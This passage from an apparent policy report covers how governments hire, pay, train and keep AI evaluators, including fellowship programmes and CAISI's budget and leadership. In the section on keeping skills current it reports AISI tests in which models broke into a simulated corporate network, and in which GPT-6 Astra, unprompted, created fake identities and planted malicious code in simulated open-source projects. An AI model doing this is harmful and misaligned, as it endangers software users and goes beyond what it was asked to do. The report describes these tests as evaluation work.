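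AISI has more money per employee than CAISI. CAISI's budget of $10 million a year, divided among 20 to 33 people, comes to between $300,000 and $500,000 each. Based on the ratio that ABC News gives, AISI has roughly $80 million, or about $800,000 per employee. AISI spends some of this on grants to outside researchers, but a new evaluator in London can still probably count on more computing power and engineering support than one in Washington.

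The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models as well as studying them. It hired its first technology specialists in 2024, on temporary contracts. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, compared with AISI's 100, but the office's total included lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants. A regulator needs lawyers to act on what its specialists find, so its total headcount is a poor guide to how many models it could test in a week.

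In 2024, Singapore designated an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The centre already had staff and laboratories, and a university can usually hire foreign researchers more easily than a ministry. But researchers outside the civil service may have less access to classified information and ministers, so this arrangement probably suits research better than emergency response.

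Tech Force instead spreads its engineers across agencies, where they learn how a department works and meet the officials who would have to act in a crisis. But a lone specialist has nobody to check their analysis and may end up doing general IT work. The US Digital Corps offers a compromise. The General Services Administration, which provides shared services to other agencies, employs the fellows and lends them out. For crisis work, a government could employ evaluators in a central institute and lend some to agencies for several months at a time. The evaluators would learn about those agencies' systems, and the institute could still recall them in an emergency.

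### What the pay gap costs a recruit

Public pay is far below what leading AI companies offer. Mahmood compares the main federal pay scale's 2025 maximum of $195,200 with median pay of over $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. The company figure comes from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay data from employees. The figure typically includes shares as well as salary, so its value depends on the share price.

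Agencies can offer annual bonuses of up to 25% of basic salary, or 50% with OPM's approval, but total pay normally can't exceed $250,600. For someone on $195,200, a 25% bonus brings the total to $244,000, so a larger bonus approved by OPM could normally add only another $6,600.

The table shows how much pre-tax pay a recruit gives up by working for the government for two years. The $500,000 column uses Mahmood's figure, and the $200,000 column is an invented example for an early-career engineer.

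| Government pay | Annual amount | Loss over two years from a $500,000 job | Loss over two years from a $200,000 job |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Force starting salary | $125,776 | $748,448 | $148,448 |
| Top of the main pay scale | $195,200 | $609,600 | $9,600 |
| Top of the scale with a 25% bonus | $244,000 | $512,000 | None |
| Usual limit on total pay | $250,600 | $498,800 | None |

Ordinary federal pay can attract many younger engineers, especially since Tech Force appoints them at grades that most civil servants reach only after years of work. It is much less competitive for the senior people who know how a frontier company trains and secures its models. Even at the highest normal federal pay, they would earn about half a million dollars less over two years.

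Experts who leave a company may also lose shares they haven't yet received, since companies often grant shares gradually over several years. According to its website, Tech Force expects participants to be able to keep such packages, but companies must review each case and may suspend payments. Government ethics officials may also have to examine each possible conflict of interest. LawAI thinks this uncertainty could discourage good candidates, especially experienced managers, who have the most to lose.

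Suppose an engineer has to sell $500,000 of shares to take a government job, and the shares then double in value over the next two years. The engineer loses $500,000 on top of the difference in salary. At the top of the main pay scale, two years in government would cost them about $1.1 million in total. If the share price fell by half instead, selling early would save them $250,000, but few employees of a fast-growing AI company are likely to expect that.

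Keeping the shares creates a different problem for the government. Officials generally can't make decisions that would benefit them financially, so an evaluator who still owns part of an AI company may have to avoid work that affects it. That could include testing its models or its rivals' models, the work the evaluator's experience suits best. The rule would be less of an obstacle for someone on leave from a cloud computing company who is helping a farm agency replace its database.

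Experts care about more than pay. Mahmood notes that many leading researchers choose an employer for its mission and for the freedom of a small organisation. The former company researchers at AISI presumably accepted less than they could have earned elsewhere. Some people who have already made money from company shares can afford a few years on a public salary. But a government that depends on them will choose from a small group and may miss excellent people with children or student debt.

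Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the private sector made it particularly hard to recruit experts in testing and evaluation, according to FedScoop. He also said CAISI could benefit from more resources. In December 2025, a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced the AI Talent Act, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2025) presented as an answer to companies that hire faster and pay more. The act aims in part to let agencies recruit people based on demonstrated skills.

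The U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), introduced in June, would let CAISI hire up to 15 technical experts at executive pay rates, PolicyRisk reports. If all 15 earned $250,600, their salaries would cost about $3.8 million a year, which is 38% of CAISI's current budget and 19% of the $20 million a year that the bill would authorise. Higher pay without a larger budget could leave the centre with better but fewer evaluators, and less money for computing.

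Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill, thought $20 million was too little. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he proposed $100 million a year and removing the limit on the number of technical experts, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures. The committee approved the bill unanimously. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a separate, broader House proposal would give the centre $300 million over three years and let it exceed the usual pay limits. That proposal would also override many state AI laws, which could delay the money despite wide support for the centre.

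Existing powers may help sooner. OPM can approve "critical position pay", which lets a few jobs exceed the normal pay limit. Mahmood also wants to let each agency appoint up to 20 AI experts outside the ordinary hiring rules, copying a Pentagon programme that hires a limited number of highly qualified experts this way. A few well-paid posts are probably the best use of limited money. One person who has run safety tests at a frontier company can train several younger evaluators, whereas a modest pay rise for everyone would still leave senior salaries far below what companies offer.

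### Fixed terms and permanent posts

A two-year post leaves little time to learn a government job. If a recruit waits six months for a clearance and then needs three more to learn how a classified team works, they have 15 months left. An interim clearance on the first day would increase that to 21 months. Someone who stays in a permanent post for five years loses the same nine months, but that is a much smaller share of their time.

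Fixed terms also require constant recruitment. A programme with 1,000 posts and two-year terms has to find 500 new people every year to stay the same size. About 440 of Tech Force's first 500 recruits started between June and mid-November 2026. If they serve exactly two years, many agencies could lose most of their Tech Force engineers in the months before the November 2028 presidential election.

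The US Digital Corps avoids some of this by ending in a permanent federal job. It graduated its largest class so far in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). An agency can judge a fellow's work for two years before deciding whether to keep them, and the fellow can find out whether government suits them. But a hiring freeze or budget cut at the end of the fellowship can remove the job the fellow expected.

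LawAI recommends a similar benefit for people who complete Tech Force. A presidential order could let agencies hire them into ordinary federal posts without competition from the public, as they already can with former Peace Corps volunteers. LawAI prefers that this eligibility last three years, so that an engineer could work at a company for a while and still return easily. It also suggests sending existing civil servants to partner companies for a year or two. They would learn how industry works and, unlike most Tech Force recruits, would already have a permanent government job to return to.

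The right mix of fixed-term and permanent posts depends on the work. Fixed terms suit people with recent experience of frontier models, because that experience goes out of date even if they stay. A testing institute with only permanent staff would need another way to find out what companies had changed since its people last worked there. Permanent posts suit those who run the testing laboratory, keep records of past incidents and know which official to call at night. An institute with only temporary staff would have to relearn all of this every two years.

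## Fellowships and training programmes that supply candidates

Many engineers never apply for government posts because they don't know which offices work on AI or what those offices need. Several organisations outside government recruit these engineers, train them and help them find a first post, which usually lasts about a year. The organisation often pays the fellow, so the office gets a member of staff without using its own salary budget.

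Most of these posts are advisory, and fellows write memos, prepare hearings and brief officials. The programmes teach policy work, so a fellow who will test models must already know how to do it.

### From application to first post

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the application process for the 2027 cohort. Applications closed on 30 August 2026. Candidates answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test. They need to know their subject but don't need policy experience.

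From January to March, successful candidates train remotely and part-time, so they can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a memo, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field. In April and May they choose which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews. Most receive more than one offer. They usually start work in the summer, nine to twelve months after the application deadline.

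Hiring through a fellowship is no faster than ordinary federal hiring, and a security clearance can add more time. But fellows learn some of how an office works before they arrive, which should shorten the months a newcomer normally spends learning it.

Horizon pays $78,000 a year to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows with at least three years' experience or a doctorate, and $190,000 or more to senior fellows, who typically have at least 12 years' experience. All fellows also get $17,000 towards benefits. Junior fellows serve six months and can work only at think tanks. The others serve a year in an agency, a congressional office or a think tank, and some stay for a second year.

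In July 2026 Horizon also recruited for a faster programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship. Ogar (2026), in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*, reported that it would place experienced people in executive branch offices as soon as possible to work on AI security. Applicants had to be US citizens, and Horizon preferred those who had held a security clearance. Senior fellows' pay starts at $250,000, almost exactly the usual limit on a federal employee's total pay, and they also get a benefits stipend. A donor can therefore pay a senior expert more than the agency normally could.

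Horizon runs a virtual Career Accelerator from September to May for people who can't move to Washington or leave their work. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) lists professionals between jobs and professors with policy projects among the programme's intended participants.

### Programmes of other designs

TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. Its fellows choose a member's office or a committee and report to a senior member of staff there (TechCongress, 2026). At the 2026 orientation, the programme's director explained the parts of a congressional memo, former fellows spoke about oversight hearings, and the new fellows visited Congress's research service. TechCongress's *Where They're Serving* reports that the cohort has 15 members, with backgrounds from defence technology to climate resilience, so not all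 of them are AI experts.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run a much larger programme since 1973. It takes scientists with doctorates and experienced engineers with master's degrees for a year. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) lists 148 fellows in the 2025–26 class, including 102 in the executive branch and 38 in Congress. Six of the congressional fellows are in a special AI cohort. Others in the class may know AI well, but the figure of 148 would greatly overstate the number of AI experts.

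Scientific societies choose and pay some of the AAAS fellows. A committee that includes former fellows selects the American Geophysical Union's candidates, according to its *Review Process*. The American Physical Society's *Congressional Science Fellowship* lists fellows' pay as $88,992, about $41,000 less than Horizon pays at its middle level.

The AAAS class shrank by 47% from the previous year, when it had 281 members according to AAAS's *Program History*. Federal cuts probably explain much of the drop, because agencies have paid for some of the places. The foreign aid agency USAID, for example, hosted AAAS fellows under a contract from 2018 to 2022, and the Trump administration closed it in 2025. Horizon, which relies on donations, has meanwhile grown.

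Research fellowships prepare people for policy work without giving them a government post. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* offers a research project with expert guidance and introductions to people in the field. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy trains its fellows through supervised policy research. In Europe, the Talos Fellowship combines training in AI policy with placements at think tanks and similar organisations. Fellows finish these programmes with written work to show and people to recommend them, but they still have to apply for government jobs in the ordinary way.

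| Programme | Where fellows work | Latest cohort | Who pays them | After the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Agencies, Congress, think tanks | 35 in 2026 | Horizon, from donations | Over 90% take full-time jobs in policy or government |
| TechCongress | Congress | 15 in 2026 | TechCongress, from donations | Over two-thirds stay in the public sector |
| AAAS | Mostly federal agencies | 148 in 2025–26 | Donors, scientific societies and some agencies | Many stay in policy |

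The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, and the figure of 35 for a single year comes from one of its job adverts. Adding TechCongress's 15 and the six in the AAAS cohort gives 56 people in a year, some of whom work on biotechnology or other subjects. These programmes could supply a useful number of advisers, but they are far too small to staff several agencies' technical teams.

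The shares in the last column also measure different things. Horizon's includes jobs in "policy", which can include think tank jobs, while TechCongress's covers the whole public sector. The figure is much lower when only full-time congressional staff are counted. TechCongress's *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of its 130 fellows, or 27%, had taken such jobs.

### Free tuition in return for government work

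CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service, which the US government has run since 2000, recruits people before they start their careers. It now covers AI as well as cybersecurity. Students get up to three years of tuition and a yearly stipend, which is $27,000 for undergraduates and $37,000 for postgraduates according to Oregon State University's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service*. After graduating, they must work in a government cybersecurity job for as long as the scholarship lasted. Graduates who don't find one within 18 months have to repay the money as a loan.

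The bargain depends on agencies having jobs to offer. CyberScoop reported that hiring freezes and budget cuts in 2025 led agencies to withdraw students' job and internship offers. Some students faced six-figure debts, and many told the outlet they regretted joining. Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025) described the same problem at the programme's January careers fair in Washington, where hundreds of students normally meet dozens of agencies.

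During that autumn's government shutdown, OPM promised a mass deferment to give graduates more time, according to CyberScoop. OPM also told MeriTalk that no graduates had needed to start repaying yet, and pointed students to state and local government jobs that would count. Those jobs might save a graduate from debt but would not give a federal agency the specialist it had paid to train. Without a deferment, someone who graduated in May 2025 would have reached the 18-month limit in November 2026.

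The disruption continued in 2026. CyberMaterial reported that CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, had cancelled its summer internships for CyberCorps students because of funding problems at its parent department. Students have to complete an internship as well as a job, and some lost a placement for the second year in a row.

The Pentagon has a similar scheme, the Cyber Service Academy, which budgets more than $100,000 a year for each scholarship. Senator Gillibrand's office warned in *5.14.25 Letter to SecDef re Cyber Service Academy* (2025) that a freeze on civilian hiring would send most graduates to private companies. Each two-year scholar lost this way would cost the department over $200,000.

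CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, has recommended making hiring more certain for CyberCorps graduates and doing more to keep them. A government could go further by reserving posts when it awards the scholarships, or by suspending repayment automatically whenever it freezes hiring. At present, students bear the risk of a hiring freeze, although only the government can decide to impose one. If students caught by a freeze tell younger students about it, the programme may struggle to recruit long after agencies start hiring again.

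### Whether fellowships change careers

A high share of alumni in government doesn't show that a programme put them there, because people who apply for a public service fellowship already want to work in public service. A fair evaluation would compare alumni with people who were just as keen and nearly as well qualified but did not become fellows.

*Getting Your Foot in the Door*, by Sciepura, Wall and Linos, compares fellows with finalists who never took part, using data on 2,141 applicants to four American programmes over 19 years. It takes the change over time in the share of fellows with government jobs and subtracts the change among those finalists. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any gap between the groups that would have stayed constant without the fellowship.

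In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap then narrowed but was still significant eight years after the fellowship began. The People Lab, the Harvard group that carried out the study, reports that finalists were more likely to work in universities, consulting, law or other private business.

Suppose that 90% of a Horizon cohort of 35, about 32 people, go on to work in policy or government. If 60% of similar finalists would have done so without the fellowship, the programme is responsible for only about ten of the 32, or a third. That is still a good result for a small programme.

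None of the four programmes in the study specialises in AI. One was the Presidential Management Fellows, whose finalists became fellows only if an agency hired them. Agencies may have picked the stronger candidates, which would exaggerate the programme's effect. AI experts also have unusually well-paid alternatives. Without a fellowship, fewer of them might join the government, but those who do join may leave sooner.

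In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, the donor adviser Founders Pledge considers it too early to judge Horizon's effect on careers with confidence. All the fellows it interviewed thought Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service, but none can know what they would have done otherwise. Horizon could get better evidence by tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected. Its cohorts are small, so it would have to combine several years' results.

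### Whether fellows change decisions

There is much less evidence that fellows improve what governments do. AAAS reports that 84% of its alumni translate scientific content to address complex problems and that 76% continued to advocate for a specific policy. These figures describe what alumni do, but officials might have made the same decisions without their help. Placement counts have the same limitation, because a fellow can spend a year in an important office without working on anything important.

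Researchers could estimate how AI fellows affect an office's work by comparing offices that got a Horizon fellow with offices that wanted one but didn't get one. Most Horizon fellows receive several offers, so some offices miss out every year. These offices are a better comparison group than all offices without fellows, because an office that asks for an AI fellow is already interested in AI. Researchers could compare the two groups' hearing questions, draft bills or testing plans from before and after the fellows arrived. Reviewers judging the quality of the work shouldn't know which offices had fellows.

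An exercise would be quicker for a government preparing for emergencies. Offices with and without fellows could receive the same fictional report of a model escaping its developer's control, and outside experts could score each office's questions and advice. Twenty offices might be enough to show a large difference between the two groups, but would be too few to measure a small one.

### The dispute over funders' influence

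In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Three senators leading work on AI laws each had such a fellow. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had one who came directly from OpenAI.

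Critics thought the fellows' network would draw Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately. They also saw a conflict of interest, because the foundation had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in government, Lazzaro reported.

By 2025 some critics had nearly the opposite complaint, that the same donors were harming the AI industry. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of spending $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. Sacks was attacking a much wider group of organisations than the fellowships. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and achieve its benefits. Matthew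 Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement behind much of this funding, told Roytburg that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics believed.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* examined Horizon. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many of its members worry about extreme risks from AI, and many want to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. The newspaper found that Horizon's own profiles described one fellow as supporting export controls at a House committee and another as researching them at the Commerce Department.

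The most specific case concerns the office of Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, which helped write letters raising concerns about the chipmaker Nvidia and China while it was hosting a Horizon fellow. Banks later introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign businesses when buying the most advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The timing is consistent with the charge of influence, but many national security conservatives want such controls for their own reasons, and Banks may have chosen a fellow who already agreed with him.

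### The programmes' replies

Horizon told the newspaper that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology, and has fellows and donors from across the political spectrum. Host offices direct the fellows' work. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican congressional offices and six with Democratic ones. A person close to Horizon said that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism, and several have published essays against heavy regulation or predictions of catastrophe.

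These replies convincingly answer the charge that donors give fellows orders, but they are weaker against a subtler kind of influence. 80,000 Hours had argued since 2019 that people worried about AI's long-term effects should enter government, so more of them may apply than people who think the danger is exaggerated. A senator can hire a sceptic instead, but must then pay the salary. Donors can therefore affect which views are cheaply available in Congress without choosing fellows or telling them what to write.

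Concentrated funding makes this concern more serious. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz's organisations, gave $11.8 million, or 39% of the total. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from other donors, so the public can't easily tell who gave it. Horizon takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs.

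TechCongress has stricter rules. It refuses money from technology companies and other corporations, says that no funder provides more than 20% of its budget, and gives funders no say in choosing fellows or offices. It also tries to avoid candidates with narrow policy agendas. Horizon would find the 20% rule hard to adopt quickly, because meeting it would have meant giving up roughly half of Good Ventures' money or finding many more donors.

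Horizon's grants averaged about $10 million a year, far less than the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on federal lobbying in 2022. But a fellow already works in a senator's office and may draft the senator's questions, whereas a lobbyist has to ask for a meeting. Other interest groups have noticed this advantage. The Bitcoin Policy Institute placed its first congressional fellows in January 2026, according to its announcement, *BPI's Inaugural Cohort of Congressional Fellows*.

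Offices can reduce this risk and still use fellows by publishing each fellow's name, previous employer, main funders and subjects of work, and by keeping fellows away from decisions that directly affect a funder's investments. Programmes that use pass-through funds could ask the original donors for permission to name them. These steps would not stop donors from favouring fellows who share their concerns, so an office that depends heavily on fellows for AI advice should also have at least one expert on its own payroll.

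## Keeping experts skilled and in post

Experts a government hires today may wait years for a crisis. In that time, AI models will change and the experts may take other jobs. The government has to give them work that keeps their skills current, and reasons to stay.

Departures hurt a team because experts take so long to replace. An American recruit who takes each step in turn needs 12 to 21 months to become fully useful. If a team replaces everyone it loses, the number of experienced people missing at any time is roughly the number who leave each year multiplied by the replacement time in years. The table applies this to an invented team of 25.

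| Departures a year | Experienced people missing if replacement takes 12 months | Experienced people missing if replacement takes 21 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| 5 | 5 | About 9 |
| 8 | 8 | 14 |

A team that loses five people a year could therefore always be short about a third of its experienced staff. Halving departures reduces the shortage as much as halving the time it takes to replace people, and may be easier for an agency that does not control security clearances.

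### Learning from a test: Zero Energy

Evaluators practise many crisis skills whenever they test a new model. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted weakness for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

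AISI tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, shortly before the company released it. AISI also tested two older OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The models had no human help. AISI concluded that they had found routes into the network that its staff had not intended. They also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's judgment that both Astra models had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability.

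The task was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test is good evidence of a large jump in ability, but it doesn't show that someone using the public version could break into a well-defended company.

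Much of this work resembles a crisis investigation. Somebody had to reconstruct what the models did over many hours to learn how they got in, and investigators would trace an escaped AI agent the same way. Staff also had to judge how far the setup error weakened their conclusions, which is useful practice because experts in an emergency will nearly always have flawed evidence. The National Cyber Security Centre helped with the design, so the two bodies had worked together on the problem before any company needed their help.

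Nobody guarded the network in the test, so staff could not practise spotting the intruder, cutting off its access or deciding which systems to shut down. An institute could add defenders to later tests and have its evaluators take turns in that role. Crisis exercises can cover the skills that these tests leave out.

Experts who test models regularly also find out when their own knowledge is out of date. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer". The first models to beat it did so the first time AISI tested them, so staff now need a harder test. Someone who spent those five months on general policy work would have learned much less about what current models can do.

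### Other work that keeps skills current

Evaluators also need to see how models behave when nobody has asked them to attack a network. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, September 2026) describes another AISI test. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. The 29.2% rate depends on the situations AISI chose, so it doesn't measure how often the model would do this in ordinary use. But evaluators who have studied those runs should recognise the same tactics sooner in a real incident.

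Unlike simulations, red-teaming with companies lets experts see how a real company responds to their findings. Its engineers may dispute a finding, or fix the weakness badly and need a second test. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by Britain's AISI but none discovered by CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems privately, but AISI has a public record of useful work with the companies, which probably helps it keep its access and recruit.

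Original research keeps experts in touch with their field and can produce tools that a crisis team needs. The White House memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to prioritize research that makes AI systems reliable, robust and controllable. An agency could let each evaluator spend part of the week on such research, for example on finding a quicker way to detect a backdoor. The agency would have to protect that time, since urgent requests from ministers or senior officials can easily fill it.

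Many government technologists get little practice of this kind because contractors do the work. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) analysed the AI systems that American agencies reported in 2025. Among the systems in full use whose origin was known, agencies had built only 28% without contractors. An official who has only supervised a contract may not know where an AI system keeps its logs or how to restore an earlier version. Agencies could learn this cheaply by placing one of their own engineers in each important contractor's team.

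Technical staff can also gain experience through secondments. At an August 2024 roundtable described in *Government as an Employer of AI Talent* (Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski, 2025), several participants wanted technical staff to be able to work in industry for a time without losing their government jobs or clearances. The Pentagon already brings in people from companies for limited terms under its Public-Private Talent Exchange. Mahmood wants Congress to extend this programme to AI jobs across the government.

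A secondment to a frontier company would teach an evaluator things that outside tests can't, including how the company trains and monitors its models. It would also create a conflict of interest, because an evaluator who hopes for a job there may judge the company's next model too kindly. Rival companies may also worry about their secrets. A government could send people to cloud providers or security firms instead, or bar staff from testing the host company's models for a year after they return. In a team as small as CAISI, a year-long bar might leave nobody to test that company's models.

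### Access, computing power and secure rooms

All of this depends on access to models before their release, which companies mostly give voluntarily. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models before deployment. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website later that month without explanation.

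President Trump's voluntary framework for cyber assessments, set up in June under Executive Order 14409, offers a separate route to early access. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), officials develop a classified test, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to qualify. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days with such a model before they give it to any outside partners. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that in August the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part.

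AISI ran the Zero Energy test in four days, so thirty days of early access is plenty of time to run a similar test but far too little to build one. An institute that waits for a worrying model before designing its test will miss that window, so it needs people and money to build tests all year.

Based on the Zero Energy figures, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000 at the median price, which is very little compared with the cost of five months of skilled work. But the runs took longer in total than the four days available, so AISI must have carried out several at once. That requires enough computing power for several copies of the network.

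Experts are harder to equip for classified work. Mahmood reports that a shortage of secure computing delays or ends government AI projects. The White House memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to plan high-security computing facilities and a range for testing AI in national security. The range depends on funding from Congress. Until agencies have such facilities, evaluators with Top Secret clearances may have to run the most sensitive tests on inadequate machines or skip them.

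Budget rules also make planning difficult. Federal agencies begin preparing a budget a year and a half before the financial year starts, according to Brookings. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate holds, the length will grow about fourteenfold in a year and a half. No team can say in advance which machines it will need to test such models. Flexible funds can help, but may not last. Transformer put CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, including $5 million from a two-year loan by the government's Technology Modernization Fund. When the loan ends, the centre will lose a third of that money unless Congress replaces it.

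### Training the officials who must act

Experts' findings are useful only if the officials who receive them understand them. Zero Energy would make a good training case. An official who heard only that a model had beaten Britain's hardest test in about five hours might panic, while one who heard that the network was simulated might ignore the result. Officials would do better to ask whether the safeguards were on, whether anyone was defending the network and whether five hours was typical. The median run took nearly three times as long as the fastest. The National Cyber Security Centre took a sensible middle position, telling organisations to reassess their ability to withstand attacks.

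The White House memorandum ordered the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of War to develop and introduce an AI for National Security Curriculum within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. The curriculum is meant to teach staff to use AI systems according to the rules and to keep them up to date on what the newest models can do, where they fail and how this affects national security.

The second purpose is close to what officials need in a crisis, but the memorandum doesn't mention practice in making decisions from test results. It also leaves "relevant personnel" undefined. A department could comply by teaching thousands of analysts to use a chatbot, without training the few people who would authorise a shutdown. Better training would start with those few people and give each of them a real evaluation report, a deadline and a decision to make.

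Brookings recommends different training for different jobs. Specialists would keep studying their own fields, senior leaders would learn enough about AI's abilities and limits to weigh decisions, and everyone else would learn the basic risks and rules. It also recommends that agencies set aside time for training and count it in annual performance reviews. The government already runs an AI training series, but busy staff have little incentive to take part.

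Agency officials must record how they test and monitor any AI system on which important decisions mainly depend. In 2025, the records for more than 85% of such systems in use lacked some of the required information. Officials may have taken precautions without recording them, but a crisis team would still have to spend its first hours finding out things that should already be on file.

### Why experts leave

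Pay only partly explains why some experts leave government after a year and others stay for ten. Frontier AI companies pay far more, but everyone who takes a government post has already accepted lower pay.

Lack of promotion may matter more. The main federal pay scale has 15 grades, and Hague and colleagues report that agencies appoint some technologists at grade 13, 14 or 15 to offer them a competitive salary. These recruits have little or no room for promotion. At a company, an excellent engineer can usually keep rising without managing anyone, and knows roughly what the next step is.

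The work itself can also disappoint people. Participants in the roundtable said that government wears down new ideas and that successes are rare. Brookings heard something similar from current and former technologists at eight agencies. Those who had turned a small AI project into a large one often credited a supervisor who gave them explicit permission to experiment. Without that support, talented people may always choose the safest option. Mahmood cites a survey in which only 47% of workers thought their workplace meaningfully recognised differences in performance.

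A weak mandate is a particular problem for evaluators. No company or federal agency has to act on what CAISI finds, and in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected at the end of that month. In his office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued for the centre's role in finding risks in Chinese models. CAISI had not resumed publication by November, ABC News reported.

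Researchers build their reputations by publishing, so the ban probably makes CAISI less attractive to them. Some intelligence agencies keep good scientists who publish very little, but those scientists know the terms when they join. ABC News mentions departures from the centre but gives no reasons, so the ban may not have caused them.

### Leadership changes at CAISI

The American centre's leadership has been unusually unstable. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed its predecessor, announced her departure in February 2025. The head of NIST, the centre's parent body, had left a few weeks earlier, so neither organisation had a permanent leader while staff worried about layoffs (Fortune, 2025).

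Accounts differ on how Collin Burns lost the job of leading the centre in April 2026. Transformer wrote that the White House removed him after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the hiring process. On either account, other candidates from frontier companies will have seen an expert from one of them agree to lead the centre and lose the post almost immediately.

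Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but had not done so by 8 November, almost four months after the resignation. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been running the centre as well. Raman, an engineer and former university dean, may have more influence in the department than a new director would. But with a large scientific agency to run, he can't give 20 or 30 evaluators much of his time.

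### The 2025 cuts and the case for a smaller workforce

The 2025 staff cuts probably hit recent AI recruits especially hard. New federal employees serve a probationary period, which can last three years in some agencies, and are easier to dismiss until it ends. Many AI experts had joined less than a year before the cuts began. The government also closed 18F, a unit that built software for other agencies, and the US Digital Service lost many of its engineers.

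Nobody knows how many AI experts left. Brookings found a little over 1,600 federal job adverts since 2016 that explicitly asked for AI skills, and at least a quarter, or about 400, dated from 2024 or later. Most people hired through those 400 adverts would still have been on probation in early 2025. This gives a rough idea of how many were at risk, although some adverts lead to several hires and others to none. The totals for whole agencies are much larger, but they are little help in estimating how many AI experts left.

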